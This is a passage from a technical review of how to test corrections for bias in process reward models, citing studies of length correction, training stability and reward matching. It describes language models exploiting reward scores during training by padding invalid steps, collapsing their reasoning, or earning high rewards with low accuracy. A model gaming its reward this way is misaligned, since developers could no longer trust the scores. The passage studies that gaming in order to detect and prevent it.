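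The adjusted score passes if it finds more first errors without rejecting more correct solutions. Results for solutions that reach the right answer through a faulty step should be reported separately, because a score that only predicts whether the final answer is correct will miss those errors. If best-of-N accuracy improves but F1 does not, the adjustment has probably made the score better at predicting final answers.

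### More candidates and a different language model

A test with few candidates can miss rare but serious errors. Suppose one candidate in 100 is wrong and outscores every correct solution. A pool of 16 contains at least one such candidate 15% of the time, and a pool of 256 does so 92% of the time. The developer should plot accuracy against pool size for the original and adjusted scores, up to at least the largest pool planned for use. The adjusted score passes if its accuracy keeps rising or levels off, and stays above the original's. If its accuracy peaks and then falls, larger pools are supplying more solutions that the adjusted score overrates.

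The candidates should then come from a language model that played no part in choosing features, thresholds or penalties, with all settings unchanged. If the gain disappears, it was probably specific to the first model's outputs. In a mathematical example, Lamparth and colleagues prove that changing only the language model from which training starts can turn the same correction from a clean success into a substitution or an overcorrection. They recommend testing at least two starting models from different families, and recording length, expressed confidence and sycophancy (a tendency to agree with the user) as well as correctness.

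### What training does to a fitted correction

A correction is estimated from a particular set of solutions and may not hold for others. Suppose long steps score 0.10 higher than short steps of the same validity, mostly because they contain written-out calculations, and a developer subtracts 0.10 from their scores. If restating the question also makes a step long but adds 0.15 to its score, a restatement still gains 0.05 after the correction. Restatements were rare in the original solutions, so they hardly affected the estimate, but training on the adjusted score makes them common.

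Training also changes how often the feature accompanies correct reasoning. For example, long steps might be valid 70% of the time when their length comes from calculation. Once the language model starts padding its invalid steps, that share falls, and a score that relied on the old association will overrate long steps.

Li and colleagues' experiment is the closest published test of an adjusted score under training, although their critic learned from final answers rather than step labels. They trained a 4-billion-parameter language model and its critic together on about 563,000 automatically checked solutions to mathematics problems, then froze the critic and used its score as the reward. Among solutions to the same problem with the same outcome, longer ones tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.43.

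To correct for length, the paper sorted 512 solutions into ten length bands and estimated how the average score varied with length. It did this separately for correct and incorrect solutions to avoid over-correction. It then averaged the two estimates in each band and subtracted that average from each solution's score.

They compared three rewards:

- **The raw score.** Solutions became 73% shorter within 100 updates, as the language model all but stopped reasoning.
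- **The score minus the length correction.** Accuracy on AIME 2026, a set of 30 competition problems, peaked at 29.2%, against a peak of 25.0% for training on checked answers. It then fell below the accuracy of training on checked answers.
- **A reward of 1 if the corrected score exceeded 0.52, and 0 otherwise.** All three runs stayed stable for more than 300 updates.

The peak of 29.2% is the best of about 25 noisy measurements, so it may overstate how well the second reward worked. The decline is better established, because it happened in every run with that kind of reward. Solutions grew longer in some runs and shorter in others, depending on how strongly Li and colleagues applied the correction. In one run, the share of solutions that finished within the token limit fell from 36% to 2%, and the critic's accuracy at ranking correct solutions above incorrect ones fell from 96.8% to 93.2%.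 Li and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to the unfinished solutions, which were unlike those the critic had learned from. The accuracy figure covers pairs from different problems, so the ranking within problems may have deteriorated more.

The threshold helps because a solution that has passed gains nothing from a higher score. After 300 updates, one of the three runs averaged 41.1% on four test sets, compared with 41.8% for training on checked answers. The starting model already scored 40.0%, so neither reward had much effect and the comparison is a weak test.

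Even with the threshold, the correction slowly went out of date. At the start, the share of solutions that earned the reward was 0.5 to 1.0 points higher than the share that were correct. By update 300, the gap had grown to between 4.5 and 5.4 points. Using checked answers for a random half of the solutions kept the gap to 1.3 points.

Training can also harm abilities that the developer isn't measuring. Lamparth and colleagues' strongest length penalty cut the average response from 204 tokens to 170 and lowered accuracy on TriviaQA's open-ended questions from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU did not change, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed the drop.

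Before a full training run, a developer should try a short one. Every 50 updates or so, people label a sample of steps from the current language model, and the developer uses the labels to re-estimate the correction and repeat the first check. The score passes if validity rises along with the reward and the new estimate of the correction stays close to the old one. If the estimate has shifted, the developer needs to refit the correction before continuing. If the reward rises and validity does not, the language model is exploiting the score. Tiwari and colleagues found that training on unadjusted PRM scores could produce rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%.

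### When long, wrong chains earn the most

Rewarding the correct final answer may not keep a PRM's errors in check, although many developers add PRM scores to such a reward expecting that it will. *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, AAMAS, 2026) shows this by calculating which solutions the combined reward would favour in the VersaPRM dataset, without training a language model. The dataset has about 84,000 solutions to 5,750 questions from many subjects, with each step labelled 1 if it is good and −1 if it is poor.

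Adding up step rewards favours long chains of plausible steps. A wrong solution with twelve approved steps scores 12, while a correct one with five approved steps scores only 6, including 1 for the answer. Of all the solutions in the dataset, 7.4% had the highest total for their question and were correct, while 3.2% had the highest total and were wrong. Wrong solutions therefore made up about 30% of the top-scoring solutions, although some of these may belong to questions that no solution answered correctly.

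One of the paper's remedies, an adapted form of Generalized Reward Matching, subtracts the solution's average step reward from each of its steps:

new reward for step t = Fₜ − F̄,

where Fₜ is the PRM's reward for the step and F̄ is the average over the solution. The new step rewards always add up to zero, so the wrong solution above earns 0 in total and the correct one earns 1. In the dataset, no wrong solution had the highest total after this change. A second remedy had the same result, while an earlier method called DELTA still left wrong solutions as 21% of the highest earners.

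This strategy differs from adjusting for a confounder. The PRM can remain biased because its rewards no longer affect which solution earns the most. But every solution with the correct answer now earns the same total reward, including those that reach it through invalid steps. The method also needs known answers, so it cannot help with best-of-N selection, where nobody knows which candidate is right.

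### What CRA and CoLD have passed

CRA and CoLD are the two corrections in this field designed for PRMs. The table compares their published results against the checks.

| Check | CRA | CoLD |
|---|---|---|
| Separation within levels | Not reported | Not reported |
| Random-feature control | Passed for average scores, not run for accuracy | No equivalent, such as shuffled lengths |
| Unedited reconstruction | Not reported | Does not apply |
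| First error | Not tested | F1 of 60.9, with no figure for the uncorrected PRM |
| Larger N | Beams of two and four only | Full version ahead at N = 2, 4, 8 and 16 |
| Different language model | Gains with Llama-3.2-3B | Gains with two stronger models |
| Training | Not tested | One run, with higher accuracy and shorter solutions |

CoLD's result for larger N is encouraging but hard to interpret. Zheng and colleagues found that the uncorrected PRM sometimes became less accurate as N grew. They attribute this to length bias, but the lengthened copies among the candidates could account for some of the decline. The version of CoLD without joint training was also slightly less accurate than the uncorrected PRM at a few values of N.

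Zheng and colleagues give examples of their bias estimator's behavior rather than a shuffled-length control. The estimator produced similar outputs for a correct and an incorrect version of the same step, and its attention hardly changed between two sentences of equal length with different meanings. This suggests the estimator depends more on length than on content, but a few examples cannot show that the gain in accuracy comes from correcting for length.

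The results with different language models are the best evidence for either method. The tables and plots Zheng and colleagues give for choosing CoLD's settings cover three older language models, so the gains with Qwen3-Next-80B and DeepSeek-V3.1 probably did not come from tuning. Song and colleagues trained CRA's autoencoders on text that included no solutions by Llama-3.2-3B, and accuracy with that model still rose. That text did include solutions by the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, and they do not say which model wrote the steps used to select features.

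Of the 30 works that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed, 13 did not measure whether the corrected reward improved a language model's responses, and five showed worse performance in at least one setting.

The most useful result missing for CRA and CoLD is a comparison of how well scores separate correct from incorrect steps with and without the correction, among steps grouped by length or by the selected feature. It is also one of the easiest to produce, because PRM800K already contains human labels for individual steps, and anyone with the code could score a held-out part of it both ways.
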